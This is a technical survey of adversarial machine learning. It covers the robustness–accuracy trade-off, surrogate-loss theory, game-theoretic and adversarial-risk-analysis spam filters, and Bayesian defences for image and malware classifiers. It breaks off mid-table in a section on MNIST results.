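*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that few real attackers need their alterations to be imperceptible. The fraudsters who tried to fool ID.me used masks and other people's pictures, neither of which lies in a small ball around an honest photograph. Some attackers also can't use every alteration inside a ball. A malware author, for example, has to produce a file that still runs.

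Mądry and colleagues agreed that better measures of similarity were needed, and called robustness to well-defined attacks a stepping stone. One argument for studying small changes is that a classifier that fails on invisible changes can hardly be trusted with larger ones. Robustness also carries over to some other attacks. Wang and colleagues trained a network only against ℓ∞ changes, and its accuracy was 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks but 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks.

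A network can be robust within a ball and still place the boundary between classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet networks labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks used to create the pictures matched people's choices about half the time on average, which the design guarantees because each choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

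Bayesian versions of these defences replace the single worst attack with a probability distribution over attacks, so the defender can include what is known about real attackers.

### The price in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Under the usual ℓ∞ limits, the robust models that Bunzel examined, 186 in all, were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one.

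The loss of clean accuracy has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. Wang and colleagues reached 83.9%, which suggests that more data and larger networks can reduce the loss further.

Whether a robust model's lower accuracy on clean images is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an ordinary ImageNet model is 91.0% accurate on clean images and gets every attacked image wrong. Wang and colleagues' network then has the higher average accuracy if more than about 9% of images are attacked within the limit. The threshold is about 7% when the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard is compared with an ordinary model that is 99.5% accurate. A defender who expects fewer attacks needs another reason to use the robust model, such as errors caused by attackers being much more harmful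 than other errors.

Part of the loss is unavoidable. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study two-class problems in which an attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to r. They measure excess error, meaning error above the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve without an attack. They prove that

½ (E + B) ≤ excess error under attack ≤ E + B,

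where E is the classifier's excess error without an attack and B is the probability that an input lies within r of a point with a different label.

This explains why accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose a small pocket of one class lies inside a region of the other. A classifier that ignores the pocket mislabels it, which raises E. A classifier that recognises the pocket makes every input near its edge vulnerable, which raises B. If the pocket is small enough, the classifier that ignores it makes fewer errors under attack, even though it makes more on clean data.

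Zhang and colleagues also work out the best possible rates of learning. One part of the excess error shrinks as the amount of training data grows. Another part depends only on r, the attacker's reach, and remains even with unlimited data, at least for the hardest distributions they consider. If class probabilities change at a limited rate across the space, and the share of inputs whose probability is within t of one half grows as the square root of t, this second part is proportional to r to the power 0.75. Halving r then removes only about 40% of it. They also show that for some attack sizes, a method that learns as fast as possible on clean data must learn more slowly under attack than the best method would.

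### When the loss is a poor stand-in for errors

The zero-sum reading has a technical weakness. Defenders want few errors, but gradients cannot minimise a count of errors, so training uses a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. An attacker who maximises this loss may not cause an error. For example, with ten classes, one alteration might give the correct class a probability of 30% and split the rest evenly among the other nine, which leaves the label correct with a loss of 1.20. Another might give the correct class 45% and one wrong class 55%, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.80. PGD is directed towards the first alteration because its loss is higher.

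Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that having the attacker maximise a surrogate loss removes any guarantee of robustness. The surrogate is never below the error count, so the defender can limit errors by minimising it, but maximising it does not necessarily produce errors. They therefore have the attacker maximise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus that of the correct class, while the defender still minimises a surrogate loss. Because the two objectives differ, training becomes a bilevel program, like Brückner and Scheffer's spam game.

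In experiments, the new method was about as robust as standard adversarial training. Its main advantage was avoiding robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on new images as training continues. The similar robustness suggests that the mismatch undermines the theory more than it harms typical results, perhaps because AutoAttack already includes attacks that try to increase a wrong class's lead over the correct one.

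With two classes, both kinds of attacker choose the same alteration, because the usual losses always rise as the score moves towards the wrong class. The defender can still end up with a poor classifier by minimising such a loss. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, discusses an example in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. Labelling every input the same way gives an error rate of 50%. A classifier that gives the centre a tiny negative score and every other point a tiny positive one has an error rate of 100% under attack, because the attacker can move any input to the centre or away from it. Yet as the scores approach zero, any convex loss, including the logistic loss, approaches its lowest possible value.

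Every convex loss fails for some distributions, but Frank notes that such distributions are unusual. If the data have a probability density, a standard convex loss fails only when the best robust classifier is not essentially unique. When the loss works, Frank bounds the remaining error in terms of the remaining loss. The bound is proportional to the remaining loss if the optimal attack leaves no inputs for which the classes are almost equally likely.

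Theory of this kind has also produced better training losses. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) tested one on CIFAR-100 against TRADES, a popular method that penalises a network when its predictions change within the ball. With the same large network, the new loss gave robust accuracy 1.12 points higher than TRADES and clean accuracy 2.54 points higher.

If errors are counted directly and the defender can choose any classifier, the zero-sum reading holds in a strong sense. Frank builds on theorems showing that the order of moves makes no difference in two-class problems, so the lowest error rate the defender can guarantee equals the highest an attacker can force by committing to an attack first. Kim and Kwon show that, under certain conditions on the attacker's costs, the lowest worst-case error computed from a finite sample is approximately normally distributed around its expected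 value, as an ordinary average is. These theorems describe the underlying problem, and the networks defenders can train may fall well short of the optimum.

### The worst case for two words

To apply the worst-case method to the two-word filter, the defender has to choose a perturbation set. Suppose it contains every insertion of "prize" or "meeting" into spam. The defender calculates the accuracy of each of the 16 rules under the most damaging insertions and picks the most accurate one. The result is the Stackelberg rule, which flags every message with "prize" and is 80% accurate.

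The two methods agree because spammers can harm this defender only by getting spam delivered, which is what they want anyway. Inserting words takes almost no effort, so they have no reason to limit it. The order of moves doesn't matter either. If spammers commit to inserting "meeting" into one in nine of their messages that lack it, chosen at random, no filter can be more than 80% accurate.

The methods give different results when attackers have a reason not to use the most damaging attack. If inserting a word costs more than a delivered message earns, no spammer inserts one. A Stackelberg defender who knows this keeps the original filter and is 85% accurate, while the worst-case defender flags "prize" and is five points less accurate. The worst-case defender also does worse if fewer than one in nine spammers can insert words. Real senders may also hold back, which would explain why Brückner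 and Scheffer's worst-case filter did so much worse on real email than their Nash filter.

The worst-case defender needs no information about costs or motives, but the answer depends heavily on the perturbation set:

| Possible alterations | Best fixed rule | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Insert either word into spam | Flag messages with "prize" | 80% |
| Insert or delete one word in spam | Flag everything except messages with only "meeting" | 68% |
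| Insert or delete any words in spam | Flag everything or nothing | 50% |
| Insert either word into any message | Flag everything or nothing | 50% |

The set that allows one change of either kind is the closest equivalent of a small ball around an image. If a defender adopted it for convenience when spammers could only insert words, the filter would be 72% accurate instead of 80%. The last set lets attackers alter innocent mail too, as the standard image tests do. Attackers can then turn any message into one with both words, so no rule can do better than having no filter.

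## A spam filter built with adversarial risk analysis

The worst-case defender of the two-word filter has to decide which insertions are possible, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. In a Bayesian game, the defender does estimate these probabilities, but has to assume that spammers share the same prior. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) also uses probabilities, but doesn't require a shared prior. An analyst using ARA advises only one side, treats the opponent's choice as random, and forecasts it by simulating the decision the opponent faces.

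### Advice to one side

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should assign personal probabilities to the other players' moves and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. On this view, several distinctions central to game theory, such as whether a game is zero-sum, matter much less, because the player needs a forecast of the opponent either way. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, trace their approach to this work and to the decision analyst Howard Raiffa, who advised one party using a description of how the others would probably behave.

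These earlier writers did not say how to arrive at the probabilities. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, supplied a framework for doing so, with counterterrorism and competition between companies in mind. The defender chooses the action d that maximises

Σ π(a) × u(d, a), summed over the opponent's possible actions a,

where u is the defender's expected utility from a pair of actions and π(a) is the probability that the opponent chooses a. To find π(a), the defender usually assumes that the opponent also maximises expected utility, but with utilities and beliefs that the defender does not know. The defender describes this ignorance with probability distributions, draws a set of utilities and beliefs from them, and works out what an opponent with those values would do. After many draws, the share in which the opponent picks a is the estimate of π(a).

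Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) models only one side's uncertainty. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) points out that in a basic game with n players who move at the same time, ARA needs n − 1 probability distributions, while a Bayesian game needs n(n − 1), because every player has beliefs about every other. With ten players, that is 9 distributions instead of 90.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) divides the defender's uncertainty into three kinds. First, the outcome may depend on chance even when both sides' actions are known. Second, the defender is unsure what the opponent wants, believes and can do. Third, the defender may not know how the opponent makes decisions, for instance whether a spammer calculates or just copies what worked before. The spam filter described next deals with the second kind. The other two are removed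 by assuming that alterations to an email have predictable results and that spammers maximise expected utility.

### From a forecast to a filter

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues built the filter in *Adversarial classification* (2018) and named it ACRA. As in the 2004 game, the training mail is clean and spammers alter only spam, so the defender can keep every learned probability except that of seeing message x′ when the sender is a spammer. Write P(x → x′) for the probability, in the defender's opinion, that a spammer who starts with x sends x′. Then

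P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x → x′) × P(x | spam), summed over every originating message x.

The filter flags x′ if

[U(spam, spam) − U(innocent, spam)] × P(spam) × P_A(x′ | spam)

is greater than

[U(innocent, innocent) − U(spam, innocent)] × P(innocent) × P(x′ | innocent).

A defender who knew the spammer's utilities and beliefs exactly could work out the one alteration the spammer would make to each x. P(x → x′) would then be 1 for that alteration and 0 for all others, and the sum would include only the messages the spammer turns into x′, which is the 2004 rule. Without that knowledge, many possible original messages each contribute a little to the sum.

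To estimate P(x → x′), the defender looks at the choice from the spammer's side. The spammer can send any permitted version z of the message, and thinks that the filter will block z with probability p(z). The expected utility of sending z is

p(z) × U_A(blocked, z) + [1 − p(z)] × U_A(delivered, z).

ACRA sets each U_A to exp[ρ × (gain − cost)], where the gain is negative for a blocked message and the cost depends on how many words the spammer inserts. A positive ρ makes the spammer risk-seeking. The defender is unsure of all these values, so it gives each a distribution. Naveiro and colleagues model the gains with gamma distributions, which a defender can set by stating a best guess and how far off it might be. The later, simpler version by Rios Insua and colleagues ignores costs and gives delivery a utility of 1 and blocking 0, so the spammer sends whichever version of the message has the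 lowest p(z).

The probability p(z) is the hardest part to model because it is the spammer's belief about the defender. ACRA gives it a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean r is the defender's rough estimate of the probability that z is spam. To make this estimate, the defender assumes that every spam message that could have become z did so, adds up the probabilities of those messages, and compares the total with the probability that z is innocent. The simulated spammer therefore expects a filter that allows for attacks, whereas the spammer in the 2004 game believed that the defender was unaware of them. The variance is k times the largest value that keeps the distribution from concentrating at 0 and 1. A small k means the defender is confident about what spammers believe.

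The simulation then runs as follows for each originating message x:

1. Draw the spammer's gains, costs and taste for risk.
2. Draw a blocking probability p(z) for every version z that the spammer could send, including x itself.
3. Compute the expected utility of each version and record the best.
4. Repeat K times. P(x → x′) is the share of rounds in which x′ was best.

### Confidence and doubt in the two-word filter

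The two-word filter is small enough to follow this by hand. Suppose a spam message contains only "prize", and the values are those from Naveiro and colleagues' experiments. The spammer gains 5 if the message gets through, loses 5 if the filter blocks it and loses 0.5 for inserting a word, and ρ is 0.5. The method above gives a mean blocking probability of 96% for the unaltered message and 84% for the message with "meeting" added. At these mean probabilities, the expected utility is 0.60 without the insertion and 1.60 with it, so the spammer inserts "meeting".

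Inserting "meeting" is less certain to be the attacker's best choice once the blocking probabilities vary. It is best in about 99% of draws with k at 0.1, and in about 76% with k at its maximum of 1. With k at 0.1, the defender expects hardly any spam to arrive with "prize" alone, so she delivers such messages and flags only those with both words, as in the 2004 game. With k at 1, she still expects a good deal of spam with "prize" alone, so she flags every message that contains "prize".

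More generally, suppose the defender thinks that spammers insert "meeting" into any message that lacks it with probability q:

| Forecast q | Best rule | Accuracy if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Flag messages without "meeting" | 80% to 85% |
| 0.11 to 0.94 | Flag messages with "prize" | 80% |
| Above 0.94 | Flag messages with both words | 80% to 82% |

The middle rule, the "prize" rule, ignores "meeting", so it is 80% accurate whether or not spammers insert that word. The other two rules rely on the forecast, and if spammers insert "meeting" half the time, the first is 62.5% accurate and the third 64%. A defender who forecasts q at 0.97 would gain less than one percentage point over the "prize" rule if the forecast is right, and could lose 16 points if it is wrong.

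The defender needs only an average forecast of q, as with r, the share of spammers who can insert words. Any average forecast of q between 0.11 and 0.94 leads to the same rule. That rule is also the Stackelberg and the worst-case choice when spammers can insert words freely.

### Tests on real spam

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on the UCI spam data, with the same 54 words as features. They ran the experiment on 100 random splits of the data, training on three quarters of the mail each time. The simulated spammer could insert one word into each message and knew the true value of p(z). The defender used each of the four sets of scores described earlier, from equal penalties to a penalty of 10 for blocking innocent mail.

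ACRA was more than 90% accurate under attack. With equal penalties and k at 0.1, the results were:

| Filter, under attack | Accuracy | Spam delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.1% | 50.0% |
| ACRA | 91.9% | 17.7% |

Accuracy fell as k rose, because a less certain defender makes vaguer forecasts. As usual, raising the penalty for blocking legitimate mail reduced false alarms and let more spam through.

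Surprisingly, ACRA on attacked mail also did better than naive Bayes on clean mail. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that preparing for an attacker may work like a regulariser. More specifically, they attribute the result to ACRA blocking much less innocent mail. The simulated spammer loses so little by inserting a word that almost no spam arrives unaltered. A message that looks like unaltered spam is therefore more likely to be innocent than naive Bayes estimates. The two-word filter showed the same effect when every spammer inserted "meeting".

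This advantage depends on spammers continuing to alter their mail. The comparison is between ACRA under attack and naive Bayes without an attack, so it does not measure how ACRA performs when nobody attacks. As the two-word example showed, a filter tuned to an attack can do badly once the attack stops.

### When the spammer departs from the forecast

The test also favours ACRA by giving the defender more accurate beliefs about the spammer than a real defender would usually have. The defender expected a gain of about 5, a cost per word between 0.4 and 0.6, and a value of ρ between 0.4 and 0.6. The spammer's actual values were 5, 0.5 and 0.5, exactly at the centre of each distribution.

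Naveiro and colleagues therefore also ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the spammer's beliefs about being caught differed from what the defender assumed. They compared ACRA with a common-knowledge filter, whose defender is certain that the spammer holds the assumed belief. They drew the spammer's actual beliefs from beta distributions centred on the assumed values. When the beliefs were close to those values, the common-knowledge filter and a version of ACRA that allowed for only small differences did about equally well. A version that allowed for large differences did worse, because it accounted for attacks that did not happen. As the spammer's beliefs moved further from the assumed values, the common-knowledge filter lost accuracy and fell below ACRA, whose accuracy stayed above 89% throughout.

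The common-knowledge filter probably misses some spam because many words are about equally useful to a spammer. A slight change in belief can make a different word the best one to insert, and the filter gives that insertion a probability of zero. ACRA spreads its forecast over several words, so it still treats the message as possible spam.

ACRA may have had an advantage in this experiment because the spammer's beliefs came from the same family of distributions that it uses for its forecasts. In another version, Naveiro and colleagues instead added a random number to each assumed value, with every number in a fixed range around zero equally likely. ACRA again held up better than the common-knowledge filter, and its accuracy stayed above 87%, so the result does not depend on the defender guessing the right shape of distribution. However, the errors still average out to about zero, and they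 affect only the spammer's beliefs, not the gains or costs. Neither version tests a defender who is wrong in one direction, for example by assuming that insertions take almost no effort when most spammers find them too much work to be worthwhile.

### The dispute over common knowledge

ARA's developers see their method as a replacement for equilibrium analysis when opponents hide what they want. Besides objecting to the assumption of common knowledge, Banks and colleagues argue that people often do not behave as game theory prescribes, that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that game-theoretic solutions tend to be expensive because they assume the worst of opponents. They concede that none of these criticisms is decisive. The criticism about expense does not apply to Brückner and Scheffer's Nash filter, which does not assume the worst.

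John Harsanyi, whose work on Bayesian games relies on a common prior, replied to Kadane and Larkey in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that game theory's solution concepts describe how to act rationally when all players expect each other to be rational. In his view, a player who ignores these concepts disregards the information that the opponent is rational and expects the player to be rational too. He thought the theory can help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

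Harsanyi, Kadane and Larkey all accept that players should maximise expected utility using subjective probabilities. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, describes this principle as almost universally accepted in game theory and Harsanyi as one of its consistent advocates. Harsanyi disagrees with Kadane and Larkey about where the probabilities should come from. He thinks they should come from analysing the game. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* explains Kadane and Larkey's position that whether an opponent is rational is an empirical question, just like what the opponent wants, and that no rule of rationality dictates the answer.

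Game theorists can also defend common knowledge more directly, by arguing that if a model is correct and the players know at least as much as the analyst, then each player knows the model, knows that the others know it, and so on. But this argument requires a correct model of both sides' payoffs, which the defender of a spam filter lacks.

ARA takes up part of Harsanyi's point. In ACRA, the defender works out how often spammers insert a word by assuming that they pursue their own interests, rather than by guessing the frequency directly. This makes use of the spammers' rationality without assuming that they know what the defender thinks. A defender who doubts that spammers are rational can mix several models of the opponent. Banks and colleagues give the example of an opponent who is equally likely to seek an equilibrium, to act without any strategy, or to respond to an opponent who has no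 strategy. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) uses a prior over types of opponent to choose a convoy's route through a city during an insurgency, and finds in a designed experiment that the traveller benefits from using ARA.

Banks and colleagues show that if the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move, ARA and a Bayesian game lead to the same choice for the defender. The attacker's type in the Bayesian game corresponds to one random draw of the attacker's utilities and beliefs in ARA. If both sides move at once, the attacker has to predict the defender's move, and the two methods can give different answers.

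### Beliefs about beliefs

That prediction leads to a regress. To forecast the spammer, the defender needs to know what the spammer expects of the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects of spammers, and so on. Game theory faces the same regress, which Hammond calls "an inevitable and fundamental part of modern game theory". Assuming common knowledge settles it by fixing every level at once.

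In ARA, the defender works up the levels of reasoning one at a time and stops when they lack the information to model the next one, using a rule of thumb or a non-informative distribution, which treats the possibilities as about equally likely. ACRA stops early. In principle, the spammer's p(z) depends on the spammer's view of everything in the defender's calculation, including the defender's forecast of attacks, but ACRA replaces all this with the mean r and some spread around it. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. If spammers reason like other people, stopping early loses little.

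The choice of stopping point can still matter a lot. *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, by Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, analyzes a two-bidder sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. It advises a bidder who values the object at 100 and thinks her rival values it between 60 and 90, most likely at 80. His bid depends on what he expects her to bid. She believes that he thinks she underestimates his valuation by about 50, and that he therefore expects her to bid only about 70% of that low estimate. A simulation of 1,000 rivals then gives a best bid of 30.6.

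Suppose instead that she has no idea what he expects, so she assumes he considers all her possible bids equally likely. His best bid is then half his own valuation, or between 30 and 45, and her best bid rises to about 44. Her opinions about the object and its value to him haven't changed, so the increase of more than 40% in her bid comes entirely from changing the assumption that ends the regress. A defender who uses ARA should try several such assumptions before relying on the answer.

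### The cost of simulating every spammer

ACRA has to model the spammer each time a message arrives. Suppose an email contains ten of the 54 words and spammers can insert at most one. The original message could then be the email itself or any of the ten versions with one of those words removed, which makes 11 possibilities. For each possibility, the filter simulates 1,000 spammers, and each spammer compares about 46 versions to send. Labelling this email therefore takes about half a million expected-utility calculations.

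The number of possible original messages grows quickly if spammers can change more words. With up to two insertions, the same email has 56 possible originals. If spammers can insert or delete any of the words, it has 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion.

The simplest remedy is to rule out alterations that spammers are unlikely to make, for instance by limiting the number of insertions or assuming that some words are off limits. Naveiro and colleagues also sample the originating messages, favouring those common in spam, instead of going through all of them. The filter keeps a running estimate of the sum and flags the message as soon as the estimate is two standard deviations above the threshold. In the table, the speed-up is the full method's running time divided by that of the sampled version.

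| Share of originating messages sampled | Accuracy | Spam delivered | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (full method) | 91.9% | 17.7% | – | – |
| 75% | 91.2% | 17.4% | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 90.5% | 19.9% | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 25% | 88.5% | 26.0% | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 84.1% | 37.0% | not reported | not reported |

The mean speed-up is much larger than the median because the filter can stop after a few samples when a message is obviously spam. With small samples, the filter mainly lets more spam through, while the share of innocent mail it blocks stays between about 1.6% and 3.2%. One would expect this from a rule that flags a message only when the evidence is clear.

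The work also divides easily among processors, since each originating message needs its own simulation. Running the half-size sample on 16 cores made it almost five times as fast. Naveiro and colleagues suggest two further ways to reduce the computation. The defender could simulate fewer spammers and add one to the count of every possible attack, so that no attack gets a probability of zero by chance. The defender could also estimate attack probabilities carefully for some pairs of messages and fit a regression model to predict the rest.

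With half the originating messages sampled, they could test ACRA against spammers who insert up to two words, on three collections:

| Collection | Naive Bayes, accuracy | ACRA, accuracy | Naive Bayes, spam delivered | ACRA, spam delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

Attackers could get all their spam past naive Bayes on the Enron and Ling-Spam datasets by adding two words to each message. ACRA caught most of this spam, but on Enron it still blocked 13.2% of legitimate mail, which few users would accept.

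Sampling helps only if the defender can list the originating messages or at least draw from them. Rios Insua and colleagues note that neither is feasible for images. Even a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so they simulate attacks during training instead of at classification.

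## Adversarial risk analysis applied to malware, images and Bayesian neural networks

ACRA works only with generative classifiers, because its sum over originating messages uses P(x | spam), which discriminative classifiers don't estimate. *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) extends ARA to discriminative classifiers. When an input arrives, the defender samples original inputs that it could plausibly have come from, runs the classifier on each and averages the results. For problems too large for this method, the defender simulates attacks during training instead.

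### Sampling the originating input

Let x₁, …, x_N be sampled originals of an observed input x′. The defender chooses the label ŷ that maximises

Σ U(ŷ, y) × [P(y | x₁) + … + P(y | x_N)] / N, summed over the classes y.

The difficulty lies in drawing the originals, since the defender would have to run the attacker's decision backwards. Running it forwards is easy. The defender takes an unaltered input, simulates an attacker and sees what comes out. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) makes many such forward runs and keeps the originals whose results resemble x′. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, combines ABC with ACRA under the name AB-ACRA:

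1. Draw an input x from the distribution of unaltered inputs, which the defender estimates from clean training data.
2. Draw a class for x, using the classifier's own probabilities.
3. If the class is innocent, leave x alone. If it is malicious, draw a set of beliefs for the attacker, as in ACRA, and make the alteration that this attacker would prefer.
4. Keep x if the result is within a distance δ of x′, and discard it otherwise. Repeat until N originals remain.

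The number δ is the tolerance. If it is zero, the defender keeps only exact matches, so the sample comes from the right distribution, but exact matches are very rare when there are many features. With a larger tolerance, the defender saves time but also keeps originals that belong to other inputs. Summary statistics ease the problem by reducing each input to a few informative numbers, so that step 4 compares only those. However, two inputs may match on the summary and still differ in something that matters.

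In the two-word filter, suppose the defender expects spammers to insert "meeting" into half of the spam that lacks it, and a message with both words arrives. With a tolerance of zero, the defender keeps 30% of the simulated messages. Of their originals, 60% contained only "prize" and 40% contained both words. The filter gives these originals spam probabilities of 95% and 33%, for a weighted average of 70%, so the defender flags the message. If the tolerance allowed one word to differ, the defender would keep 87.5% of the simulated messages, but the average would drop to just under 50% and the message would get through.

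Even with exact matches, averaging the predictions does not give quite the right answer:

| Message received | Average prediction of spam | Exact probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 95% | 90% |
| neither word | 53% | 36% |
| both words | 70% | 73% |
| "meeting" only | 9% | 15% |

The errors arise because only spammers alter their mail. If a message arrives with neither word, nobody has inserted "meeting", which is some evidence that the sender is not a spammer. The averaging method leaves out this evidence because it reuses the filter's prediction for an ordinary message with neither word. It therefore flags such messages, which the exact calculation would deliver, and its accuracy is 76.5% instead of 80%. The errors are easy to fix in this example, because step 2 already draws a class for each original, and the share of kept originals whose class is spam gives the exact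 probability.

### Why a malware detector needs summary statistics

Exact matching quickly becomes impractical in malware detection, one of the problems that Gallego and colleagues have in mind. If a detector reads 76 yes-or-no features of each program, there are more than 10²² possible inputs, so a simulation would hardly ever reproduce the observed one. If the defender compares programs on only 12 of those features, there are 4,096 combinations, and matches become common enough to collect.

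The defender must pick the 12 features carefully, because choosing the originals without the other 64 loses any evidence those hold about this program. The defender must also limit the simulated attacker to alterations that leave the program able to run, since otherwise the forecast will include attacks that nobody can make.

### Moving the simulation into training

The accept-or-reject loop does not work for images. The defender would need a model that generates realistic pictures, and would then reject almost all of them because they look nothing like the one received. A few numbers can summarise a list of yes-or-no features, but a picture is much harder to summarise without losing the small changes an attacker makes. The defender would also have to repeat the whole search for every picture received.

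The alternative resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacks are random. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Víctor Gallego's thesis, gives the attack as a series of noisy gradient steps:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε × sign(∇ₓ log P(y | xₜ, θ)) + noise with variance 2ε.

Without the noise, each step would only lower the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The noise makes repeated runs produce many different harmful images instead of a single worst one. The defender can also draw the step size and the number of steps at random, or switch between kinds of attack, to represent uncertainty about the attacker's methods.

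The attacker may be unsure about the network as well. To represent this, the defender adds noise to the weights at each training step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η × ∇ [log P(y | x, θₜ) + log P(θₜ)] + noise with variance 2η.

Here η is the learning rate and P(θ) is a prior over the weights. Half of the training inputs are clean and half are attacked. This procedure, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, yields several plausible sets of weights, and the defender averages their predictions. The defender can then classify an input with only a few runs of the network, without simulating attackers.

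In the thesis, a two-layer network was 99% accurate on the MNIST digits. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one large gradient step, cut its accuracy to about 50% at the highest strength tested. ARA training gave better protection against FGSM and a version of PGD limited by ℓ1 distance than ordinary adversarial training did, particularly when the attacks were strong.

The UCI spam data record words only as present or absent, so gradient steps make no sense, and the defender used only the uncertainty about the weights. Logistic regression with this protection was 94.6% accurate under attack, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary version on clean mail. A protected neural network was 96.0% accurate under attack, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary version on clean mail. As with ACRA, it would be more useful to know the protected filters' accuracy on clean mail.

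It is not clear how much of the improvement on images comes from forecasting attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the noise in the first formula has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 14 times the deliberate step. Taken literally, the formula trains the network on images whose pixels have changed mostly at random, and that alone may account for some of the improvement. Success on MNIST is also weak evidence for a defence, because many defences are widely known to fail on other data, as Feng, Rudner and colleagues note in *Attacking Bayes* (2024).

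### The attack as a random channel

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, put both kinds of defence into one model. They treat the attack as a random channel, P(x′ | x, θ), which is the probability that an original x arrives as x′ when the network has weights θ. ACRA's forecast P(x → x′) is one such channel. Others can be plain noise, a standard attack with random settings, a mixture of attacks, or a second neural network trained to attack the first.

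The classifier in this model is a Bayesian neural network. It averages its predictions over the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data, rather than using a single set of weights as an ordinary network does.

A defender who acts during operation trains the network on clean data and, when x′ arrives, infers what the original might have been:

P(y | x′) = the average of P(y | x, θ) over θ from the posterior and x from P(x | x′, θ).

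To avoid building a model of clean images, Arce and colleagues use the training images as the only candidates for x. For a given set of weights θ, each training image xᵢ counts in proportion to P(x′ | xᵢ, θ), the probability that the channel would turn it into x′. They call this purification, after earlier methods that try to restore a clean image before classifying it. Their offline purifier counts every sampled set of weights equally. The online purifier counts a set more if it makes x′ more probable, so each attack updates the purifier slightly.

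A defender who acts during training changes the objective instead. For each training example, the probability of the correct label becomes an average over simulated attacks, so the posterior over weights satisfies

log P(θ | data) = log P(θ) + Σᵢ log [average of P(yᵢ | x′, θ) over x′ from the channel] + constant.

This model assumes that each training label depends on an altered copy of the input. The assumption is false, because altering an image of a 7 does not change which digit someone wrote, but it means the defender does not have to infer the originals later. Arce and colleagues use a small linear example to prove that the two defences generally make different predictions. In that example, the defences can agree on every input only if x′ reveals the original exactly.

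Adversarial training is a limiting case of the defence during training. If the channel always produces the worst alteration in the perturbation set, the average contains a single term, log P(yᵢ | xᵢ*, θ), where xᵢ* is the worst version of xᵢ. If the defender also gives all weights equal prior probability and keeps only the most probable weights, the defender maximises the sum of these terms. This is the same as minimising the worst-case loss if the loss is −log P(y | x, θ).

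Randomised smoothing is a limiting case of the defence during operation. It takes three assumptions:

- The channel adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
- Every possible clean image is equally plausible in advance.
- The network has a single set of weights.

If x′ is x plus normally distributed noise, and every x is equally plausible beforehand, then x given x′ is distributed as x′ plus noise, because a normal distribution is symmetric. The defender therefore averages predictions over noisy copies of the received image, as in smoothing. This derivation makes the odd assumption that a picture of static is as plausible as a picture of a digit. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues is unaffected, because its proof makes no assumption about which images are plausible.

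Arce and colleagues also show why the output of an earlier method, Bayesian Adversarial Learning (Ye and Zhu, 2018), is not a posterior. The method alternates between drawing weights that give a low loss on the attacked data and drawing attacked data that give a high loss for those weights. Such alternation normally samples from a joint distribution of weights and data. No joint distribution fits here, because one that favours low losses when the data are fixed must also favour low losses when the weights are fixed. The method may still work in practice.

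### Results on handwritten digits

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST with a small convolutional network. The attacker knew the network and could change each image by up to 2 in ℓ2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest allowed change, spread evenly, moves every pixel by about 7% of its range.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
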